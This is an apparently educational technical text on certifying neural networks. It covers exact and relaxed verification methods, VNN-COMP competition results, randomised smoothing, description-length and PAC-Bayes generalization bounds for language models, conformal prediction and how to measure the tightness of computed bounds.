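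a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·d, a ≤ z − l(1 − d).

These constraints force a to equal 0 when d is 0 and z when d is 1. A general-purpose solver such as Gurobi can then minimise 2.5 − a₁ − a₂. It returns the exact minimum of 0.5 and an input that produces it, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

The solver begins by letting each switch take any value between 0 and 1. With l = −2 and u = 2, the largest value it can then give a is 0.5z + 1. This is the upper line from CROWN, so the solver's first bound is also −0.5. It improves this bound by fixing switches at 0 or 1 and solving again. Tight limits save a lot of work. With limits of −10 and 10 instead of −2 and 2, the first bound would be −8.5. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won both competitions, therefore tightens the limits with α-CROWN before it applies integer programming, which it does only for smaller networks.

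### Why the exact problem is NP-complete

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes" answer. Deciding whether a network has a counterexample is in NP, because running the network once on a proposed counterexample shows whether it is one. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The proof that the counterexample problem is NP-complete converts a logical formula into a network, as Wang and colleagues did for output ranges.

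Suppose one condition in the formula is "p or not q or r", with 1 for true and 0 for false. It fails only when q is true and p and r are both false. ReLU(q − p − r) is 1 for that case and 0 for the other seven cases. The network has one such ReLU for each condition, and its first output is 1 minus their sum. This output is 1 when every condition holds and lower otherwise.

The network's inputs can also be fractions, and setting every variable to 0.5 would satisfy all conditions of this three-part form. To exclude such inputs, a second output adds up ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) over every variable p. Each term is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input for which the first output is at least 1 and the second is at most 0 therefore exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied. Deciding whether formulas of this form can be satisfied is NP-complete, so verification is NP-complete too.

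VNN-COMP has a benchmark built on the same idea, called SAT ReLU. It contains 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, with up to 100 variables each. A hundred variables have about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false, but three tools solved all 100 instances in 2025. Random formulas of this size may be much easier than the worst case. PyRAT found counterexamples for all 50 satisfiable formulas but proved only 9 of the others unsatisfiable. Proofs are harder because they have to cover every combination, whereas a search can find a counterexample by luck.

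### Branch and bound

Branch and bound starts with a bound that is quick to compute and splits the problem wherever that bound isn't good enough. In the example, linear relaxation gives a bound of −0.5 for the whole problem, which isn't good enough, so the verifier splits on the sign of z₁.

If z₁ ≤ 0, the first ReLU is 0. Relaxing the other gives y ≥ 1.5 − 0.5z₂, which is at least 0.5, so this case is finished. If z₁ ≥ 0, the first ReLU equals z₁, and relaxing the other gives y ≥ 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. This bound is still −0.5 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, so the verifier splits again, on the sign of z₂. If z₂ ≥ 0, then y = 2.5 − 2x₁, and if z₂ ≤ 0, then y = 2.5 − x₁ − x₂. Both are at least 0.5. The verifier has proved the exact minimum with three cases instead of all four combinations of signs, because the first case didn't need a second split.

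These splits would not have improved the bound from interval arithmetic. When z₁ and z₂ are both at least 0, interval arithmetic still allows each of them to reach 2, so its bound stays at −1.5.

The β in α,β-CROWN refers to using the signs in the bound itself. When z₁ and z₂ are both at least 0, the formula y = 2.5 − 2x₁ gives an upper bound of 4.5, at x₁ = −1. But x₁ cannot be −1 here, because z₁ and z₂ would then add up to −2. Since neither z₁ nor z₂ is negative, adding them to the formula keeps the upper bound valid. They add up to 2x₁, so the bound becomes 2.5 − 2x₁ + 2x₁ = 2.5, the true maximum. The verifier can choose what multiple of z₁ and of z₂ to add, and it searches for good multipliers as it does for good slopes.

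A verifier can also split the input ranges. In the example, cutting the range of x₂ into five strips of width 0.4 raises the interval bound on each strip to 0.1, which proves the property. Input splitting works well when there are few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks have five, and Agate, an early-stage tool in the 2026 competition that combines interval bounds with input splitting, proved 85 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that the best tools proved. For an image with 3,072 inputs, halving every range once would create about 10⁹²⁵ boxes. PyRAT therefore splits the inputs of small networks and the ReLUs of larger ones.

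There can still be too many cases to check. A verifier that checks 100,000 cases a second would take about three hours if 30 ReLUs all needed splitting in every combination, and about four months if 40 did. Much of the research on branch and bound aims to discard cases earlier, for example by adding inequalities that every real input satisfies but the relaxation does not. Kaulen and colleagues report the α,β-CROWN team's own estimate that its latest such improvement cut running time by more than half on one group of control problems.

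### Choosing a method

| Method | Result for the example | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | y ≥ −1.5 | During training, or as a quick check of a network trained with interval bounds |
| Linear relaxation | y ≥ −0.5 | For many properties or a large network, if some "unknown" verdicts are acceptable |
| Satisfiability solving | No input gives y ≤ 0 | For a yes-or-no question about a ReLU network, especially one with many logical conditions |
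| Mixed-integer programming | Minimum of 0.5, at a stated input | For a small network, when the exact worst case matters |
| Branch and bound | y ≥ 0.5 | For most other properties, when relaxation fails and there is time to continue |

It makes sense to look for a counterexample before trying any of these methods, because finding one immediately disproves the property. In the example, gradient descent on y quickly reaches x₁ = 1, where y is 0.5, and can go no lower. This suggests that a proof is worth attempting, though it isn't a proof itself. The methods also overlap more than the table implies. NeuralSAT uses relaxed bounds, integer-programming solvers use branch and bound, and α,β-CROWN uses almost everything in the table.

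### What the competition measures

An instance in VNN-COMP consists of one network, one property and one time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Researchers propose the benchmarks, and the competing teams vote on them. Benchmarks that at least half of the teams support form the regular track, and the rest form an extended track. The organisers run every tool on rented machines that cost the same, and teams can choose machines with or without a graphics processor (GPU). The time limits within a benchmark should add up to no more than six hours.

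A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. A timeout, a crash or an "unknown" earns nothing. Guessing therefore gains points only if more than 93.75% of the guesses are right. That strongly deters guessing in a contest, but the threshold would be far too lenient for an aircraft. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to supply it, and the organisers check it by running the network on it.

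The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and the others score proportionally. Every benchmark therefore has the same weight, whether it contains 12 instances or 1,080. Seven tools completed the 2025 contest. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, and the organisers presented the results in Lisbon on 24 July. The table shows the regular-track results for the tools that entered both years and for two notable newcomers.

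| Tool | Main approach | 2025: place, instances solved | 2026: place, instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear relaxation with branch and bound | 1st, 2,575 | 1st, 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | Several methods, with branch and bound | Did not enter | 2nd, 3,108 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes with branch and bound | 3rd, 2,092 | 3rd, 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | Satisfiability solving with relaxed bounds | 2nd, 2,437 | 4th, 2,637 |
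| NNV | Geometric sets of reachable outputs | 5th, 1,101 | 5th, 1,991 |
| CORA | Zonotopes with splitting | 4th, 1,872 | 6th, 1,776 |
| SuperSimple | Counterexample search and linear relaxation only | Did not enter | 9th, 1,551 |
| nnenum | Geometric sets of reachable outputs | 6th, 1,596 | 11th, 1,378 |
| SobolBox | Sampling and local search | 7th, 1,439 | 12th, 559 |

The 2026 regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances and Vibecheck 92%, while PyRAT came third with 79%. Researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

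The number of instances a tool solves can mislead. In 2025, 1,080 of the 2,575 instances the winner solved came from safeNLP, whose sentence classifiers have only about 4,000 parameters (weights and offsets) each. Some verdicts that count as solved are not proofs. SobolBox's developer describes its "holds" verdicts as unsound because they rest on a search that found no counterexample. On larger networks, NNV can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. In 2026, the organisers scored at least one answer as wrong for 8 of the 13 tools, including the winner.

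The totals for the two years are not comparable either, because the benchmarks changed. A fairer comparison uses a 200-instance benchmark from both years, in which networks classify small photographs from the CIFAR-100 dataset. On the same type of machine, α,β-CROWN solved 129 instances in 2025 and 160 in 2026. Part of this increase may be due to chance, since the benchmark's images are selected at random.

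### How large the networks are

Kaulen and colleagues give the number of parameters in each benchmark's networks and the number of inputs that can effectively vary. The table shows a selection.

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 |
| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
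| ViT | Classifying images with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifying images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet | Classifying images | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| TLL Verify Bench | Synthetic test functions | 17,000–67 million | 2 |
| cGAN | Generating road images | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying images | 138 million | About 150,000 |

Most of the networks with tens of millions of parameters have very few inputs. The last entry for VGGNet16, which seems to be the exception, describes only the hardest of its properties. Some of its properties allow changes to a single pixel, and others allow changes to more of the image, up to all 150,528 values.

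A change to one pixel leaves most of the early computation unchanged. The first layer of this network applies 64 filters, each covering a 3 × 3 patch of pixels, so one pixel affects at most 9 × 64 = 576 of the layer's 3.2 million units. The effect spreads in later layers, but if the change is small, most ReLUs stay on the same side of zero and need no splitting. If only one number varies, the network's output follows a series of connected straight segments, which a verifier can in principle trace from one end to the other.

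The number of parameters determines how long each pass through the network takes, but the number of passes the verifier must make depends much more on how many ReLUs are unstable than on how many parameters there are. The 138 million figure is therefore no evidence that a tool can verify a network of that size when every pixel may change. An assessor who sees a claim about a large verified network should ask how many inputs varied and by how much.

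Two networks that compute the same function can take very different amounts of time to verify. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites networks to turn stable ReLUs into unstable ones, which makes the networks harder to verify without changing what they compute.

### Unknown verdicts, filtered benchmarks and timeouts

Linear relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.5 in the two-input example, so it returns "unknown" for both the true property y > 0 and the false property y > 0.6.

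SuperSimple's results indicate how often this happens. The tool searches for a counterexample, tries linear relaxation, and returns "unknown" if neither succeeds. In 2026 it solved 46% of the regular instances. It found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 and 1,982. Simple search was therefore enough to find most of the counterexamples, but relaxation was not enough for most of the proofs. Some of the difference may be due to hardware, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

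The choice of instances also affects these figures. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, SuperSimple found all 33 counterexamples that the winner found but proved no properties. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, had removed every image that plain CROWN could verify. It filtered TinyImageNet in a similar way. For the ViT benchmark, it also removed images for which an attack found a counterexample, so almost all the remaining instances are hard to prove or disprove.

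This filtering helps researchers distinguish between good tools, but it makes a tool's success rate lower than it would be on randomly chosen images. Other choices make the task easier. The ViT networks have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of images correctly. For NN4Sys, a benchmark of networks that help run databases and video streaming, the proposers replaced a tree of small networks with one larger network because verifiers could not easily handle the original. An assessor therefore cannot use a VNN-COMP success rate to estimate how likely a verifier is to succeed on a new product, and has to run the verifier on the product's own network and properties.

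Timeouts are the other common failure. Ladner and colleagues report that Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six image classifiers to be easy to certify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out. Those runs would take 35 days on a single machine. Kaulen built a benchmark of 60 instances from these networks, including 18 from runs that had timed out. The competition's winner solved 38 of the 60.

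Timeouts can affect which network looks safer. Two of the six classifiers share a basic design and were trained to withstand the same changes to the same kind of images, but one is wider. The verifier certified the narrower network on 66.04% of the test images and the wider one on 60.28%, meaning that the network classifies those images correctly and provably keeps the right label. But 6.58% of the runs timed out for the narrower network and 14.33% for the wider one. The networks presumably classify the unresolved images correctly, because a misclassified image is itself a counterexample. The true share of robust images could then be anywhere from 66.04% to 72.62% for the narrower network and from 60.28% to 74.61% for the wider one, so the wider network may be more robust despite its lower certified share.

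## Computing guarantees from samples

A verifier analyzes a network's weights, so it slows down or fails to reach an answer as networks grow. Sampling methods only run the network and record its outputs, so they can be used on networks of almost any size. But their guarantees have a small, stated probability of being wrong, and most depend on an assumption about the distribution the inputs are drawn from.

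### Tests without a failure

The earlier example of 299 correctly labelled images follows a general rule. If a network fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate consistent with passing all n tests, at 95% confidence. This rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

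Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only about 2.3 times as many tests, because the 3 in 3/n becomes 6.9. A failure or two also raises the limit only modestly. At 95% confidence, it is about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two. The failure rate being claimed matters more, since a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹, takes about 3 billion tests without a failure. A computer that processes 1,000 images a second could run that many image tests in 35 days, but if each test is an hour of driving, one car would need about 340,000 years.

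Even for images, other requirements usually limit testing more than computing time does. The tests have to be independent, and 3 billion video frames from 1,000 drives are not, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If only the drives are independent, finding no failures shows that at most 0.3% of drives contain one. Someone also has to recognise each failure, which for images usually means knowing the right label. The count applies to only one version of the network, so a developer who fixes a failure by retraining has to start the count again.

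### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing applies the same rule to noisy copies of a single image and turns the result into a guarantee about every small change to that image. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) use any classifier f to build a new classifier g, which gives each image the label that f is most likely to give after random noise is added to every pixel. In practice, a program estimates this label by running f on many noisy copies and choosing the most common result. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1.

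Let p be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label. If p is above 1/2, g gives the same label to every image within a distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values. With σ = 0.5, the radius R is 0.64 if p is 0.9 and 1.16 if p is 0.99. A fuller version of the formula gives a larger radius when several labels share the remaining votes.

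The proof is based on the classifier that, among all those with the same p, would lose votes fastest as the image moves. Its boundary is flat, at right angles to the direction of movement, and exactly σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image. The winning label keeps its majority until the image reaches that boundary. For any other f with the same p, the label keeps its majority for at least that distance. Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone cannot justify a larger radius, since f might be the worst-case classifier.

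Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certification program estimates it from noisy copies of the input. It uses 100 copies to guess the winning label, then 100,000 new copies to find a lower bound on p. It abstains if that bound is not above 1/2.

Suppose f gives all 100,000 copies the same label. At 99.9% confidence, the zero-failure rule gives a lower bound on p of 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. Φ⁻¹ of this bound is about 3.81, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is about 1.91. Because the vote is unanimous, this is the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify at this noise level, even if f gives the same label to every possible image. Ten times as many samples would raise the limit only to 2.17.

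An assessor can use this limit to check published results. Cohen and colleagues report that a classifier with noise level σ = 0.5 certified 19% of test images at a radius of 2.0. Their usual settings, 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, cannot certify a radius that large at this noise level. Either this result used different settings or the table lists the wrong noise level.

Cohen and colleagues' other results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, show how much the noise reduces accuracy. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of test images and certifiably right on 49% at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, it was right on 44% and certifiably right on 12% at a radius of 3. These figures were modest, but in 2019 no other certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds, and they certified a sample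 of 500.

A radius of 1 allows one pixel to change by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. If all 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet input change together, even a radius of 1.91 allows only about 1.25 levels each. Many VNN-COMP properties limit each pixel separately, so their radii are not directly comparable to these. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes negative results about smoothing and later work that certifies regions of other shapes.

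The guarantee covers only g. Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes nothing about f, so it gives no information about the label f assigns to any single image. g can be right even when f mislabels the original photograph, as long as f labels most of the noisy copies correctly. A company that certifies g but ships f to save time therefore has no certificate for its product. The proof also assumes exact real-number noise, which a computer can only approximate.

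Each prediction from g requires running the vote. With 100 noisy copies, this took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph, but g abstained on 12% of them because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can still force frequent abstentions by moving an image almost to the edge of its certified region, where the vote is nearly tied. Abstaining may be acceptable if a person can take over, but it is less acceptable in a moving car.

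Smoothing has an advantage over ordinary testing because the assessor generates the noise, which leaves little doubt that the samples are independent and come from the right distribution. The remaining risk is that an unlucky sample produces a wrong certificate. At 99.9% confidence per image, up to 10 in every 10,000 certificates could be wrong on average.

### Bounding error by description length

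The zero-failure rule applies only to tests that played no part in choosing the network. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions, each with a true error rate of 1%, and tests each on its own 299 images. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To bring this below 5%, the developer can test each version on 597 images, which cuts its chance of passing by luck to 0.25%. The number of images per version only doubles because it grows with the logarithm of the number of versions.

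Training chooses among far more than 20 networks, and it does so using the very examples on which the developer measures training error. The description-length bound applies the same correction to all the networks that training could have produced:

1. Take one network, fixed before anyone sees the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray, the chance that its true error exceeds its error on n independent examples by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²).
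2. Agree in advance on a code that writes every network as a string of bits, such that no string is the beginning of another. If a network's string has K bits, the sum of 2⁻ᴷ over all networks is at most 1.
3. Allow each network a failure probability of δ·2⁻ᴷ. Together, these add up to at most δ.
4. Set exp(−2nt²) equal to δ·2⁻ᴷ and solve for t.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the code then satisfies

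true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

A network with a million 32-bit parameters has a K of 32 million. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 13.6, or 1,360 percentage points, so the bound is vacuous. If someone can describe the network in 5,000 bits, the square root is 0.17. The square root reaches 1 at about 173,000 bits, or 22 kilobytes.

The developer must choose the code before seeing the training data. Otherwise, the developer could invent a code that describes the finished network in one bit. If the 5,000-bit description reproduces the network only approximately, the bound applies to the approximate copy, and the developer has to measure that copy's training error separately.

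A fresh test set usually gives a much tighter bound than the training data does. With 10,000 new images, there is only one network to consider, so K is 0 and the margin is 1.2 percentage points. An assessor who can get fresh data from the right source should normally use it. Researchers compute bounds from training data mainly to explain why networks with more parameters than training examples work on new inputs.

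### How computed bounds changed opinion

In 2017, theorists widely accepted that bounds based on the size of a network's weights explained generalization at least qualitatively. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) evaluated leading bounds of this kind on real trained networks and found them vacuous. It then obtained a nonvacuous bound using PAC-Bayes, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".

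A PAC-Bayes bound covers a random network, which draws new weights from a distribution Q for each prediction. The bound replaces the length K with KL(Q‖P), the divergence between Q and a distribution P fixed before training. A wide Q specifies the weights less precisely and so tends to cost less, much as a rough address is shorter than an exact one. Dziugaite and Roy used the inequality

kl(training error ‖ true error) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (m − 1),

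where m is the number of examples and kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

One of their networks had 471,000 parameters and learned from 55,000 images to distinguish handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The divergence was 5,144 nats (about 7,400 bits). These values make the right-hand side of the inequality about 0.094. With a training error of 2.8%, the largest true error that satisfies the inequality is about 16.1%, which matches the published bound.

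Across six networks with up to 2.4 million parameters, the error bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. The true error, estimated on test images, was about 3%, so the bounds were loose but far from vacuous. As a check, Dziugaite and Roy trained the network with 471,000 parameters on random labels, which leave no pattern to learn. The divergence rose to 201,131 nats, and the bound correctly became vacuous.

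The usual way of proving such bounds is uniform convergence, which sets a single limit on the gap between training error and true error for a whole class of networks. If the class includes networks that have memorised random labels, the limit has to be large enough to cover them too. In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter showed that, in some settings, these bounds are nearly vacuous even when the class contains only the accurate networks that gradient descent finds. They also computed several published bounds and found that these could grow with the size of the training set, although the true error fell. The description-length bound avoids the problem with memorised labels because it sets a different limit for each network.

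Language models raised a further difficulty because the bound requires a loss with an upper limit, and their usual loss has none. That loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token (a word or part of a word), so it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, limited the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of random guessing, which keeps every token's probability above a fixed minimum.

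They also needed a short description of the model. They trained a network with the design of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, starting from random weights that anyone can regenerate from a seed. Training changed only a short list of numbers, which a fixed rule expanded into changes to the weights. The description therefore had to include little more than that list.

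The compressed model's loss was provably at most 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. Its loss on held-out text was 10.53, so the bound was fairly tight. An ordinarily trained GPT-2 had a lower held-out loss of 4.35, but its bound of 70.76 was vacuous because it exceeded the loss from random guessing. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, its bound on next-token error became vacuous, which suggests that the original bound depended on real structure in the text.

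This bound treats each document as one example. A training set has far more tokens than documents, but the tokens in a document depend on each other. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) used Azuma's inequality, which allows such dependence as long as each token is compared with its expected value given the text before it. This let them compute bounds for Meta's LLaMA 2 models, changing only the precision of the weights, which they reduced to two bits. The table shows the bounds on next-token error, the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction is wrong, alongside one of the earlier results on digits.

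| Source | Network that the bound covers | What it bounds | Proved limit | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | 471,000 parameters, with new random weights for each prediction | Error on new digits, in two classes | 16.1% | 50% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 small, trained in compressed form | Next-token error on new documents | 96.41% | 99.99% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters, at 2 bits each | Next-token error in contexts from the dataset | 47.50% | 99.99% |
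| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters, at 2 bits each | Next-token error in contexts from the dataset | 58.26% | 99.99% |

The LLaMA 2 bounds look much better partly because they cover an easier case. They apply if the source produces the next token again for passages already in the dataset, but not to new passages, such as a user's prompt. The larger model has the weaker guarantee because of its size. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the description-length formula adds about 6 percentage points to the bound for the smaller model and about 20 for the larger one.

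Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) reduced this penalty in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. If C is the description length in nats divided by the number of tokens, the largest term in their bound is proportional to C instead of √C, which makes the term much smaller when C is small. In their worked example, a model has 20 training tokens per parameter and takes 3 bits per parameter to describe. Its training loss is about 2 nats per token, and under the bound its true loss can be at most about 1.8 nats per token higher.

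A loss of 2 nats corresponds to giving the actual next token a typical probability of 14%. At 3.8 nats, that falls to about 2%, still far better than a random guess among 50,000 tokens. Finzi and colleagues computed the bound for Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, after compressing the models to 4 bits per parameter and smoothing their predictions. The bound improved with model size, but they had to leave out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because the compression failed. Like the LLaMA 2 bounds, theirs covers only next-token prediction on passages from the dataset, and they acknowledge that the quality of the text a model writes may matter more.

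Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) found a much shorter code. In *Requential Coding*, they train a student model on text that it generates itself, and a teacher model trained on real data selects which samples to keep. The code records only those selections, which take few bits when the two models nearly agree. For models trained with the best balance of size and data, the code takes about 1 bit per parameter. In the worked example from Finzi and colleagues, going from 3 bits per parameter to 1 would cut the largest term from about 1.2 nats to 0.4. Qiu and colleagues report the best bounds so far for models with billions of parameters. However, these bounds cover only the student, so a company that deploys the teacher has no guarantee for it. Writing out the full code can also be too slow to be practical, so Qiu and colleagues calculate only its length.

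Another way to shorten the description is to code only what changed. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes an existing model as given and codes only the changes that further training makes to it. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) leaves the weights unchanged and applies the bound to the choice of prompt. Even then the description can be too long: if all 50,000²⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens have codes of the same length, 100 examples give a vacuous margin of 105 percentage points. The remedy is to use a code that gives likely prompts shorter descriptions, and to choose that code before anyone sees the examples.

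*Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) does not encode the parameters and bases its certificate partly on held-out error. An assessor should compare any such certificate with the simple margin for a fresh test set, which may be just as good and needs fewer assumptions.

### Conformal prediction

All these bounds concern a network's average error, but a doctor with one scan may want to know how far to trust one answer. Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The simplest version works as follows:

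1. Set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. Give each a score that is high when the network did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right label.
3. Sort the scores from low to high. For 90% coverage, take the score in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 999 examples, the threshold is the 900th score. If it is 0.8, the set contains every label to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.2. The guarantee requires the new example to be exchangeable with the 999, meaning that any ordering of the 1,000 is equally likely. The new example's score is then equally likely to fall in any of 1,000 positions, and the chance that it falls in the first 900 is 90%. In symbols,

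P(the set contains the right label) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the accepted miss rate, here 10%. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses, this requires no assumptions about the model. A poor network gets the same coverage as a good one, but its sets are larger. Coverage alone is therefore a weak claim. A program that returns every label 90% of the time and no label otherwise also has 90% coverage. An assessor should ask how large the sets are as well.

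The guarantee is an average over inputs. Suppose 90% of scans are easy and 10% are hard. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 98% of easy scans and only 18% of hard ones, the overall coverage is 90%, and nothing in the output shows which scans are hard. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input when the data may follow any continuous distribution. A hospital can calibrate separately for groups it can identify, such as scans from each clinic, but splitting 999 scans among ten clinics leaves only about 100 for each.

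The guaranteed coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 examples, the true coverage for one particular set will usually be between 88% and 92%. With 99 examples, the range is about 83% to 95%.

Exchangeability fails when the data shift. If the hospital begins to treat sicker patients and half its scans are now hard, coverage in the example falls from 90% to 58%, although the network and the threshold have not changed. If the hospital knows the new mix, it can weight each hard calibration scan by 5 and each easy one by 5/9, then choose a new threshold. This works only if scans and diagnoses within each group are distributed as before. A new scanner that changes how every scan looks would break that assumption.

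The hospital can detect a shift by checking the sets for new cases once their diagnoses are known. At 90% coverage, about 30 of 300 sets should miss the right diagnosis, and the probability of more than 45 misses is below 1%. At 58% coverage, about 126 sets would miss it. But the diagnoses may take months to confirm, and doctors will be relying on the sets in the meantime.

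## Measuring how tight a computed bound is

The usual way to measure tightness is to bound the worst case from both sides, using a proof on one side and an attack (a search for the worst input) on the other. For the two-input network in the earlier example, linear relaxation proves that the output y never falls below −0.5, and gradient descent finds an input at which y is 0.5. The true minimum therefore lies between −0.5 and 0.5. An assessor can compute the gap between these bounds without knowing the true minimum, provided that both bounds concern the same network, inputs and quantity.

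The gap matters only if the requirement falls inside it. The proof already establishes that y > −1, and the attack already refutes y > 0.6, so neither requirement needs a tighter bound. The requirement y > 0 lies inside the gap, so it remains undecided.

A wide gap can come from a loose proof, a weak attack or both, and its width doesn't show which. The assessor can put more effort into both the proof and the attack and see which result changes. In the example, splitting into cases raises the proved bound to 0.5, while further descent never gets below 0.5, so the proof was loose. In another network, restarting the attack from new points might reduce the lowest value found from 0.5 to −0.4, which would mean the first attack was weak. On a large network, extra effort may change neither result, and the assessor can then report only the range.

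The two bounds can also contradict each other. If a verifier proved that y is at least 0.6 and an attack found 0.5, at least one of them would be wrong. The verifier may have a bug, the attack may have left the allowed set of inputs, or the two programs may have loaded different versions of the network. If one of the bounds comes from random samples, it may also be wrong by chance. The first check is to run the network on the attack's input. Because such contradictions can expose verifier bugs, people also test verifiers on networks with planted counterexamples.

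### Image classifiers at one standard setting

For a whole test set, the same method gives a range for the share of images on which a classifier is truly robust. The lower bound is certified accuracy, and the upper bound is the share of images the classifier still labels correctly after an attack. Researchers often compare classifiers on CIFAR-10 with every pixel allowed to change by up to 8/255 of its range.

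In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained one network design, the seven-layer CNN7, in many ways and measured both sides. The table shows some of their results at this setting.

| Training method | Correct on unaltered images | Correct after attack | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.27% | Not reported | Not reported |
| PGD (trains on attacked images) | 78.71% | 35.93% | About 0% |
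| EDAC (a stronger version of PGD) | 78.95% | 42.48% | About 0% |
| IBP (trains on interval bounds) | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| SABR (intervals around attacked images) | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP (mixes PGD and IBP) | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |

The last three rows are examples of certified training, which produces networks that are easier to verify. IBP training computes interval bounds for each training image and adjusts the weights to improve the worst case that those bounds allow. This overestimates how badly the network can do, whereas an attack underestimates it. MTL-IBP therefore minimises a weighted average of the two losses:

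(1 − τ) × loss on the attacked image + τ × loss from interval bounds,

where the developer chooses τ between 0 and 1. SABR computes interval bounds for only a small box around the attacked image. Neither of these losses is a valid bound on the worst case. That doesn't weaken the certificates, because a separate, sound verifier checks the finished network.

For the MTL-IBP network, the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy differ by only 0.61 percentage points, or 61 of the 10,000 test images. The true robust accuracy is therefore known almost exactly, so a better verifier could improve the certified result very little. The main limitation is the network itself, which mislabels 46% of unaltered photographs.

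The PGD network survives attack about as often and classifies unaltered images correctly far more often, but its robustness is almost entirely unproved. The "about 0%" in the table comes from ten images, none of which the verifier certified within 1,000 seconds. If those ten are typical, the verifier's success rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The true robust accuracy could be close to 35.93% or far below it.

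Larger networks survive attacks more often. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a page that collects results from a public leaderboard, gives 71.1% for a 2023 WRN-70-16 model by Peng and colleagues under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. Comparing this figure with the 35.41% does not show that certified training halves robustness, because the 71.1% is an upper limit that a stronger attack could lower and the networks differ greatly in size.

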